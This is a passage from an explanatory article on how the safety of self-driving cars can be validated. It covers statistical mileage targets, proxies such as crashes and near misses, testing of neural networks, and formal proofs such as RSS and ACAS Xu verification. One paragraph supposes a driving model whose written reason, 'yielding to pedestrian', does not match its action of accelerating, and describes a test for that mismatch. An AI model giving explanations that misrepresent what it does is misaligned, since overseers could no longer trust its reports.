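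The safety target for cars is much looser than the one for aircraft. At 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 270 times the aircraft figure, and a large fleet in service can eventually drive far enough to test against it. In a later note, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who think they set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

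### What prior evidence buys

The formula leaves out everything the engineers knew before the first test drive, whereas Bayesian statistics can take it into account. An assessor starts with a prior, which spreads belief over the possible death rates, and updates it with the test results. With a flat prior, which favours no rate over another, the required distance is again 275 million miles. Another standard prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on rates near zero and lowers the distance to 176 million miles. Because this reduction of 99 million miles comes from the choice of prior and not from new information about the car, Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn engineering knowledge into a better one.

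Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, offer a more careful way to use such knowledge, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only a belief that it can defend, for example that there is a 90% chance that the death rate is at or below a design target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever is least favourable to the developer. For a test without deaths, that prior puts the 90% exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the human rate, where an inadequate fleet is hardest to detect. Bayes' rule then gives:

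confidence after n miles = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Here θ is the prior belief, ε the design target and p the human death rate. Suppose the target is a tenth of the human rate and the developer wants to reach 95% confidence. With a prior belief of 90%, the fleet needs to drive 76 million miles without a death, little more than a quarter of the original distance. With a prior belief of 50%, it needs 300 million, more than with the flat prior, and at 10% it needs over 520 million. A weak prior belief increases the distance required because the method's conservative assumptions add more miles than the belief removes.

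A death during the test makes safety harder to prove, because the least favourable prior can then put all the favourable belief at a rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. To avoid this, the assessor has to assume a lowest possible rate above zero. This is reasonable, since tyres and brakes can fail on any car.

The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose development process has succeeded on every previous project. After n successes in n projects, and with no other information, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 86%, which would reduce the test to nearly 120 million miles. But this assumes that someone has shown that the five earlier products met the target, which raises the same problem. Design evidence is also scarcest for the newest technology. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*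 (2020), which extends the conservative method, notes that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance. The method works well with a strong prior, but developers of self-driving cars will struggle to justify one.

### Where the assumptions break

These calculations all assume that the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition for counting test miles as evidence. The imaginary fleet of 100 cars covers 1.8 million miles a month, so if each monthly update restarted the count, the count would never pass 1% of the required distance. Developers want to carry the old miles over, arguing that updates fix faults. They usually do, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can add a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm it might do.

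Test driving must also represent the conditions the cars will meet in service. A hypothetical fleet might cause 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles on clear roads and 100 per 100 million miles in snow. If 1% of its driving in service is in snow, its overall rate is 1.2, slightly higher than that of human drivers. A developer who tests it only on clear roads has a 58% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The arithmetic of the test would be correct, but the result would apply only to clear roads. Keeping the cars off the road in snow would solve the problem if they could detect snow in time. Poddey and colleagues would not rely on mileage alone because test driving can be unrepresentative in this way.

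Finally, the formula treats deaths as independent events. One crash can kill several people, and cars that share software can all make the same mistake on the same day, for instance when a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights. Clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If deaths always came in pairs, a fleet with the human death rate would have a 22% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test instead of 5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by adding a second unknown to the conservative method, the chance that one failure directly follows another, and the assessor then needs evidence about that too.

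### Counting commoner events

Counting something that happens more often than deaths would shorten the test. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep crashes from becoming fatal. He read the required distance off RAND's graph as about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

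Whether that works depends on a simple identity:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. The test measures only how often the machine crashes, so it supports a conclusion about deaths only if the machine's crashes are no deadlier than people's. Seat belts and air bags are a reason to expect this for people inside the car, but they don't protect pedestrians. A car could avoid nine-tenths of human crashes, mostly low-speed bumps, but sometimes fail to see people crossing at night. If one in ten of its remaining crashes were fatal, it would cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate, despite crashing one-tenth as often.

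The proxy also has to measure the same thing for human and automated drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles up to 2015, but seven of these were too minor for an official report. Counting all 11 gives about 850 crashes per 100 million miles, while counting only the other four gives about 310. The human rate also depends on which crashes are counted. It is 190 per 100 million miles for reported crashes and 382 when an estimate of unreported ones is included.

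A proxy such as crashes can stand in for deaths if a developer can put an upper limit on how often it leads to a death with that particular machine, and if it misses no common cause of death. It must also be counted the same way for the machine and for human drivers, and updates must not change how often it leads to a death. Nobody can confirm all of this before release without data on deaths. Injuries offer a partial check because, among human drivers, they are about 70 times as common as deaths. If a fleet's crashes cause injuries unusually often, that is an early warning that the crash count makes the fleet look safer than it is.

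ISO 21448 goes further and counts hazardous behaviour that usually harms nobody. In an invented example, a car sometimes brakes for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind in one case out of ten, it fails to stop in one out of five of those cases, and one in 20 of the resulting collisions causes serious injury, so one false braking in 1,000 leads to serious injury. If the acceptable rate of serious injury from this cause is one in 100 million miles, the acceptable rate of false braking is one in 100,000 miles, and driving 300,000 miles without one is enough to demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence. Betschinske and colleagues rate this method among the best developed, but warn that the probabilities can depend on the system. For example, a car that brakes falsely mainly under motorway bridges will more often have someone close behind.

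They compare ten ways of reducing the test distance. A developer could drive difficult roads more often than customers will, then correct the results for the difference. If rainy nights make up 2% of normal driving and 40% of the test, each failure on a rainy night would count as a twentieth of a failure. The principle is sound, but they found nobody who had used it to justify a shorter road test, since it requires knowing how often every relevant condition occurs. A developer could also replay recorded drives through new software, but only if the sensors stay the same. They conclude that none of the ten can fully replace road driving. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and Continental, which supplies carmakers, funded the work.

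### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are even more common, but the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting them does not by itself show how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate that likelihood. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of records.

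The analyst first needs a measure of how close each event came to a crash. A common one is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. As *NsBM-GAT* (2025) explains, the analyst can take either the worst value in each block of time or all values beyond a threshold. The analyst then fits a curve to these extremes and extends it to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash.

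With the threshold method, the chance that an event beyond the threshold ends in a crash is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where y is the distance from the threshold to the crash, σ is the scale of the tail and ξ is its shape. Suppose a fleet's time to collision falls below two seconds once every 1,000 miles, and σ is 0.2 seconds. If ξ is 0.1, the fleet crashes about once in a million miles. If ξ is 0, for which the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), it crashes about once in 22 million miles, and if ξ is −0.1, it never crashes. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so it would be hard to tell from the data which of these three crash rates is right.

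Results on real traffic are mixed. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies by Åsljung and others whose estimates from ordinary driving agreed with crash statistics and needed much less distance than a conventional test, but the estimates changed considerably with the measure of closeness. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied the theory to sensor data from Waymo's cars. There were no confirmed crashes to compare with, so the study tested how well the model predicted the number of near misses in data held back from the fit. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few milder ones, which weakens confidence in the method because it has to extrapolate beyond the most severe near misses. The study estimated the risk at particular road sites, so it is not evidence about the safety of Waymo's software.

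Extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, with the same causes. This is plausible for a driver who follows too closely, since reacting slightly later can turn a near miss into a collision. It is less plausible for software, which Littlewood and Strigini observe tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of inputs rather than under gradually increasing stress. A car that keeps large gaps from everything it detects will have few near misses, so the extrapolation will predict few crashes. But the car may still hit a pedestrian it fails to detect, and its earlier near misses may have given no indication of that risk.

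## Why learned components are harder to validate

Nobody has written rules that reliably identify a pedestrian in a camera image, so developers use neural networks for that task. A neural network is a long calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds it labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. The trained network often works well, but it does not fit the methods engineers use to assure ordinary software.

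### How a network breaks the chain of assurance

Ebert and Weyrich's braking rule, to brake if a person is ahead and the speed is above 5 km/h, shows what those methods rely on. The rule is a specification, so a tester can judge any result against it. Each line of code traces back to a requirement, so reviewers can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for. Coverage shows whether the tests have exercised every condition. When a test fails, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it, and retests it and whatever depends on it.

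The first difficulty in validating a neural network that detects people is defining "person". An engineer might define a person as an upright figure between one and two metres tall that moves on two legs, but this excludes toddlers, wheelchair users and anyone kneeling to change a tyre. Each correction needs further exceptions, and even a perfect verbal definition would not specify which patterns of pixels satisfy it.

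Developers train a learned component on examples, which take the place of written requirements. If the data show two million pedestrians and none of them uses crutches, nothing in the data requires the car to recognise people on crutches. A reviewer can't find this gap by reading a document. The data can also contain requirements that nobody intended. If almost all the pedestrians in the images are on zebra crossings, the network may come to rely on the stripes and miss people who cross elsewhere. Developers who tell labellers to skip anyone less than 20 pixels tall in the images are also deciding how far away the car must detect people.

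Engineers also can't trace a fault to a line of code, because the code is a short routine of multiplications and additions that is the same for every image. The fault is spread over the weights, and no single weight represents crutches. Because the routine is the same for every image, one image can be enough to run all the code.

To repair the fault, developers add pictures of people on crutches to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, so the new network may miss people whom the old one detected, and the old test results are only weak evidence of how it will perform. Ebert and Weyrich, writing on InfoQ, criticize the lack of repeatable and effective test coverage for updates.

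### Koopman and Wagner's five challenges

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, treat learning as one of five obstacles to testing driverless cars by the usual process, the V model of ISO 26262. Engineers work down the left side of the V from requirements through design to code. They test up the right side, where each kind of test corresponds to a document on the left. Koopman and Wagner contrast this with a practice they consider all too common, in which a team tests the whole system, patches whatever fails and tests again.

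An autonomous car has no driver to deal with burst tyres and software errors. Its requirements are complex because they have to cover everything a driver does. *Non-deterministic* algorithms can respond differently to the same test, for instance because a planner tries routes at random, so a single pass is weak evidence. The car must also be *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a fault, because it cannot just switch itself off on a motorway.

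The remaining obstacle is *inductive learning*, which means inferring a general rule from particular cases. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans may wrongly infer that all swans are white, and another white swan will seem to confirm it. A network's rule may be wrong in the same way, and the error is harder to catch because nobody can read the rule to check whether it makes sense. The network may also overfit, matching accidental details of the training examples and doing badly on new ones.

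Developers guard against overfitting by holding back some of the data for testing. But if the training and test images come from the same drives, a kind of pedestrian missing from one set will probably be missing from the other. Developers also have to replace test images that they use for training. Suppose a network fails on 50 test images, the developers add those images to the training data, and the next version passes them all. They still need new images to find out whether the network has learned anything more general than how to handle those 50.

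Koopman and Wagner propose three ways to work around these problems, which they do not expect developers to solve inside the learned component. They suggest releasing vehicles in easy conditions first and relaxing the limits in phases, injecting faults to test unusual situations more efficiently, and pairing the complex software with a simpler monitor that engineers can assure by existing methods. The monitor is attractive because it may not need to identify pedestrians. If lidar detects something solid in the car's path, the car can brake for it however the network has classified it. But this works only for hazards that are simple to describe. Such a monitor would not help with a police officer raising a hand at the kerb, because recognising the gesture is the difficult part.

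### The search for a new kind of coverage

Other researchers tried to repair the chain by finding a replacement for code coverage. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small units of calculation that make up a network, and it counts as covered if its output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons covered by at least one input / all neurons

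In tests on three versions of a steering network that Nvidia had designed, ten random road images exercised 100% of the code but only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons, which suggested that most of what the networks had learned was still untested.

DeepXplore then generated tests to activate more neurons. It started with a photograph for which the three networks agreed on the steering. From the networks' weights, it calculated which change to the image would push one network's answer away from the others' while activating an inactive neuron. It made a small change in that direction and repeated the step until the networks disagreed. In most of the driving tests, it could only make the whole image lighter or darker. From 2,000 starting images per run, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network. In one example, a network correctly steered left on the original photograph but steered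 right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

The researchers used disagreement between the networks as the test oracle, so they did not have to label thousands of images. This method misses mistakes that all the networks share, which are likely because the three were versions of one design. Each test was also a single photograph, so the results do not show how often a moving car would have recovered in the next fraction of a second.

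*DeepTest* (2017) used a different oracle on three networks from a public contest for steering software. It altered road images by adding fog or rain, blurring them, or shifting and rotating them. Nobody had specified the correct steering angle for each altered image, but it should be nearly the same as for the original, because fog, for example, does not change the road's path. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *DeepTest* reported an error when the squared steering error on an altered image was more than λ times the average on the originals. Lowering λ catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. The method revealed thousands of errors, but the relation holds only for small changes. Shifting an image far enough sideways effectively puts the car in a different place on the road, where it should steer differently.

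*DeepTest* also reported that neuron coverage varied with the steering angle and cited this as support for using coverage to guide tests. The evidence was thin, since the correlation was 0.78 for one network but only −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, two of them Nvidia's steering designs. They used standard attacks, which change an image slightly to make a network fail, and added a term that rewarded spreading activity over more neurons. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage caused more failures. Of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, only two showed a strong positive correlation, both for a network that reads handwritten digits,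 and 33 showed a negative one. Suites with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images.

As Harel-Canada and colleagues gave more weight to coverage, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of that fall may come from the method, since a search with two goals has less freedom to pursue either. They claim only a lack of correlation, and they counted only failures under artificial attack. Still, anyone who wants to use neuron coverage to measure test quality has to show that it tracks something worth finding, and this study found hardly any sign that it does. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier tools succeeded because they searched for faults, and that coverage contributed little.

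The measure is also unstable. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' data, the original images covered 78% of the neurons in one Nvidia network with the threshold at zero, but only 0.7% with it at 0.75. Pei and colleagues counted 1,560 neurons in that network, while Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 82,669. With a low threshold, coverage can be nearly complete while many faults remain unfound. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and its own tests found further failures beyond that point.

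Later measures, such as Neural Coverage, avoid thresholds but have other problems. Neural Coverage uses the variance of the neurons' outputs, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower it. In their example, two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron have a variance of 100, and adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Counting only the tests that raise the value prevents the drop, but the total then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in their experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

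### Changed roads and changed weather

Distribution shift is a difference between conditions in service and those in the test data. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) measured its effect on three leading prediction networks trained on the Argoverse data, which was recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami. Each network had to predict the next three seconds of a vehicle's movement from the previous two seconds and a map of the lanes.

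The researchers left the road unchanged up to a point five metres ahead of the vehicle and bent the rest into a single turn, a double turn or a wavy road. To make sure a human could drive the new road, they limited the vehicle's speed to √(μgR), where μ is the tyres' grip, g is gravity and R is the radius of the tightest bend. With μ set to 0.7, a bend with a radius of 50 metres allows about 67 km/h. For each scene they tried up to 60 bends and kept the one that worsened the predictions most. They also tested a rule-based predictor, which assumes that vehicles follow the centre of the lane and obey the laws of motion.

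| Predictor | Original roads | Single turn | Double turn | Wavy road | Worst of all bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF (network) | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP (network) | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| LaneGCN (network) | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Rule-based | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of scenes in which at least part of the predicted path left the road. If a car relied on a prediction that an oncoming vehicle would drive into a field, it might treat the lane as free.

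The search chose the worst bend for each scene, so 66% is not the failure rate to expect in a new city. But even at a third of the maximum curvature, LaneGCN left the road in 35% of scenes. The researchers also compared the generated scenes with 20,000 map samples from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico to find similar real roads, and the network failed on some of them.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned a shortcut. In most of the training scenes, a vehicle's past movement was enough to predict its future, so a network could score well while making little use of the map. On the bent roads, the past movement contained almost no information about the turn ahead. Ordinary testing could not reveal the shortcut, because it worked equally well on the test scenes. When the researchers trained LaneGCN further on examples that included bent roads, its failure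 rate fell from 66% to 46%, and its accuracy on the original roads did not change. This is a useful improvement, but most of the failures remained, whereas a programmer who corrects a wrong line of code would expect the fault to disappear.

Newer systems show the same sensitivity to weather. *GraphWorld* (2026) presents a planner and tests it on nuScenes-C, a set of recorded drives with artificially corrupted sensor data. The planner's average collision rate was about twice as high in simulated snow, rain or fog as on the clean recordings. It still did better in bad weather than the rival planners, including SparseDrive, which it was designed to improve on and which had roughly double GraphWorld's collision rate.

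That test is open-loop, meaning that the software proposes a path and a program checks whether the car would have hit anything by following it, but the recording does not change in response. In a closed-loop test the car moves as the software directs, so a small error can put it where another error is more likely. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) ran two well-known networks, UniAD and VAD, in closed loop, first in steady traffic and then among vehicles that behaved aggressively towards them. Both drove markedly worse among the aggressive vehicles, although the images were as clear as before.

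Tests on real vehicles avoid doubts about artificial snow and fog, but they are slow. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes more than 740 test executions, of which 298 used only the model, 298 connected it to real hardware and 119 used a vehicle. The real driving took over 48 hours, spread across several months. For the final comparison, the researchers drove an original and a retrained network with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare, wet roads and heavy cloud, three times in each condition. Three runs per condition can expose a serious weakness but cannot establish a low failure rate, because a network that fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing all three.

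### Why average accuracy misleads

Developers usually summarise a network's performance as an average. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The three driving networks that DeepXplore fooled so often had accuracies above 99.9%, which Pei and colleagues calculated as one minus the mean squared steering error. A mean squared error of 0.0009 can come from a harmless error of 0.03 in every image, or from an error of 0.3 in one image out of a hundred and perfect steering in the rest.

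Errors also persist over time. A car's camera takes many images a second, so successive images are almost identical. If the network misses a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge in one image, it will probably miss them in the next.

Suppose the network processes ten images a second, misses people in 1% of images on average, and has one second in which to detect a pedestrian. A single detection is enough to make the car brake. The chance of hitting the pedestrian depends on how the misses are distributed:

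| Distribution of the misses | Average misses per image | Chance of missing a person in all ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Each image has an independent 1% chance | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 1% of people are hard to detect and missed in 90% of images; others are almost never missed | 1% | About 1 in 290 |
| 1% of people are missed in every image; others never | 1% | 1 in 100 |

All three networks would get the same score in a test that counts images. Extending the car's time to two seconds lowers the chance in the middle row only to about one in 820, because the people who are hard to detect remain hard to detect.

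Correlation between images also makes a test set effectively smaller than it looks. If each pedestrian appears in 100 successive images, a set of 100,000 images contains only 1,000 people. If one in 5,000 pedestrians is of a particular kind, there is an 82% chance that the set includes none of them. Testers should therefore count people or encounters instead of images. They should also report results separately for groups such as children, wheelchair users and people at night, although this reveals weaknesses only in the groups they thought to separate.

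An average can also hide cases that a repair made worse. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a network while it is driving to help it cope with changed conditions. Under heavy simulated camera noise, the method improved the driving scores of all five networks tested on ten simulated routes. Where several configurations were available, the study reported the one with the highest score, which biases the results in the method's favor. In a separate analysis, larger initial errors tended to shrink more, but in some scenarios the errors grew. A network that adjusts itself while driving is also no longer the version that the engineers validated.

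### Modular and end-to-end designs

The designs differ in how much a tester can examine between the cameras and the steering. A modular design keeps perception, prediction and planning separate, so a tester can inspect or change what passes between them. One test compares the perception software's object list with the real positions of people. Another gives the planner a false list, with a pedestrian deleted or two metres out of place, and checks whether the car still drives safely. Tests of the planner do not need images, so they run quickly. After a car hits a pedestrian, investigators can check whether the pedestrian was on the list, which tells them where to start looking for the fault. All of this is possible even when every module is a neural network.

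An end-to-end design trains one network to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. In a modular design, the perception module typically passes the planner a list of objects, and details that don't fit the list's format are lost. The label "pedestrian, standing", for example, omits a police officer's raised hand. An end-to-end network has access to the whole image and could learn to respond to the gesture if the training data contain enough examples. But testers no longer have an object list to work with. For most tests, they have to supply complete, realistic sensor data and judge the resulting driving, and a failure gives little indication of its cause.

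Some end-to-end networks, including UniAD, also output detected objects and predicted paths as intermediate results. These outputs help testers look for faults, but they are weaker evidence than the interface between separate modules. In a modular design, all the planner's information about a pedestrian has to pass through the list of detected objects. Inside a single network, other information can reach the planning stage without appearing in the list, so a correct list does not guarantee that the plan took the pedestrian into account.

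Developers first train vision-language-action models on large collections of text and images, then teach them to drive. The models can produce a description or a reason in words along with the manoeuvre. A tester can check whether the words are true, but has to check separately whether they explain the driving, because a model might write "yielding to pedestrian" and accelerate. One test is to remove the pedestrian from the image and see whether the words and the manoeuvre both change.

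Driving models built on vision-language models, which answer in text, may be less sensitive to unfamiliar conditions because of their broad training. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) compared them with conventional end-to-end networks under sensor faults and simulated bad weather. On a relative measure of collisions, where values near 100% are good, the conventional networks rose as high as 908% in extreme weather, while the language-based models stayed between 100% and 200%. Language-based models that reasoned in several written steps did worse than the others, and *RoboDriveVLM* suggests that a misreading at one step carried over into the next. If so, written reasoning can make a model less reliable as well as easier to inspect. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) tested how well vision-language models understand scenes in real bad weather and found several systematic limitations, so the good results in simulated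 weather need confirmation on the road.

### The case for learned components

Defenders of learned components can reply that hand-written rules are worse. No complete specification of a pedestrian exists, so it is unfair to fault networks for lacking one, and a hand-written rule covers only the cases its author thought of. A network trained on people in thousands of different coats will usually recognise a person in a new coat. Engineers can prove some properties of a network mathematically and test the rest statistically, by running a fixed version on many recorded encounters and counting the misses.

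This argument is strong for perception, and the testing can be efficient. Suppose a car has to detect a person in its path once every 100 miles, and every miss is fatal. To match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the network can miss at most about one person in 920,000. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes 2.75 million encounters without a miss. Those encounters would take 275 million miles of ordinary driving, but developers can collect them faster on busy streets and replay the recordings to each new version of the network, as long as the sensors stay the same.

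But the encounters, like test miles, have to be independent and representative. A test on the original Argoverse roads in Pittsburgh and Miami would have given LaneGCN an off-road rate of about 1%. That figure was accurate for those roads, but no amount of data from them would have revealed the failures in Paris or Hong Kong.

Networks also do not generalise better than rules at every task. On the bent roads, the rule that vehicles follow their lanes never failed, while the three networks failed in most scenes. The test favoured the rule because it measured only whether the predicted path stayed on the road. In real traffic, drivers also change lanes, cut corners and turn into driveways, and a predictor that uses only the centre of the lane will not predict these movements. A developer could combine the rule with a network by rejecting any predicted path that leaves the road, but the car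 would then be unprepared for the occasional driver who does leave it.

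## What mathematical proof can establish

A test shows how a system behaves on one input. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including infinitely many that nobody will ever try. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) writes such a claim as:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

Here X is the set of inputs, f is the system's calculation and ψ is the property that every output must have. A single input whose output lacks the property, called a counterexample, refutes the claim. Verification programs search for counterexamples and can prove the property by showing that none exists.

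A proof's certainty applies only to the mathematical model. If the model describes the brakes or the other drivers wrongly, the car can crash even though the proof is valid.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, is a prominent attempt to prove that a car drives safely. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to express the legal duty of care mathematically. They start from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

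For the first rule they calculate how much room a car needs behind another one travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The values in the last column are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe gap between the cars | To be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
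| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | Weakest braking of the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes as gently as the rules allow. During a response time of half a second, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

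Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than this. The rear car must then brake by at least b once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. The car starts in a safe situation. It cannot crash while the gap is safe, and if the gap becomes too small, the formula guarantees enough room to brake. Every dangerous period therefore ends without a crash, and the same argument applies to the rest of the drive. When several cars are nearby, the car works out the required response to each separately and follows the strictest.

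Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never *causes* a crash, where the cause is whoever failed to respond as the rules require. The proof does not show that the car will never crash. In their example, a car on a busy motorway is surrounded by others and may have nowhere to go if one swerves into it. If everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy. If the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. A developer could avoid this by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but the safe gap would then be 68 metres, and cars keeping such gaps would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the assumed values, because these values determine how much risk from other drivers a car may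 ignore.

The proof also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the sensors report 20, a gap of 43 metres is 11 metres too short, and in the worst case the cars collide at about 34 km/h. If the sensors miss the front car altogether, the system never applies the formula to it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use statistics, not proof, to validate perception. Their target is one death in a billion hours of driving, which they say would take about 30 billion miles to support by driving alone. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough if the planner follows RSS and at least two independent sensing systems can detect each object. For example, if each system makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, engineers can demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence with 90,000 hours of error-free data. If the errors are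 independent, the chance that both systems fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. But fog can blind a camera and a lidar together, so the argument now depends mostly on the claim of independence, and 100,000 hours of data may be too few to check it.

Written proofs can contain mistakes too, and programmers can make errors when implementing a correct formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reduces both risks. It restates the RSS rules for following and braking in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof about moving objects, and proves that no collision occurs. It then derives Python code from the model in steps that preserve the proof.

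*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a different objection, that the original paper expresses the cars' motion in equations but not the rules in logic, so nobody can derive what the rules imply. This matters because sensible rules can conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves note that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

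### Following every input through a network

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works with a formula that people wrote. A neural network has no such formula for its behaviour, but it is still a fixed calculation, so a program can analyse it for a whole range of inputs at once. Reachability analysis does this by calculating a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from those inputs. If that set contains nothing unsafe, no input in the range can produce an unsafe output.

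Many networks use a simple operation called a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take an invented network with two such neurons:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Engineers want to prove that the output stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. Each neuron produces a number between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This estimate is correct but too wide to prove the property, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons can't both be positive. The program can narrow it by splitting the range of x at zero. The first neuron is always 0 for negative x and the second is always 0 for positive x, so the output is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property.

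The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Each ReLU has two states, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs try to determine the states of most neurons by calculating bounds, and split only those that remain undecided.

For a network that controls a moving machine, the analysis has to follow the machine over time. The program starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates every command the network might give, works out the set of positions and speeds possible a fraction of a second later, and repeats. Each step slightly overestimates this set, and the excess can build up until the set includes a collision that could never happen. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, mention a car keeping a safe distance as a use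 for one such tool, CORA.

### The aircraft networks

Early verification experiments could handle only networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied verification to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because certified aircraft computers have little memory, developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes.

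Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advice with the lowest score. Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but there are infinitely many possible encounters between any two of those.

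The Reluplex program extends a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities to handle ReLUs. It lets candidate solutions temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only after several repairs have failed. It often had to split only about a tenth of the neurons this way to settle all the others.

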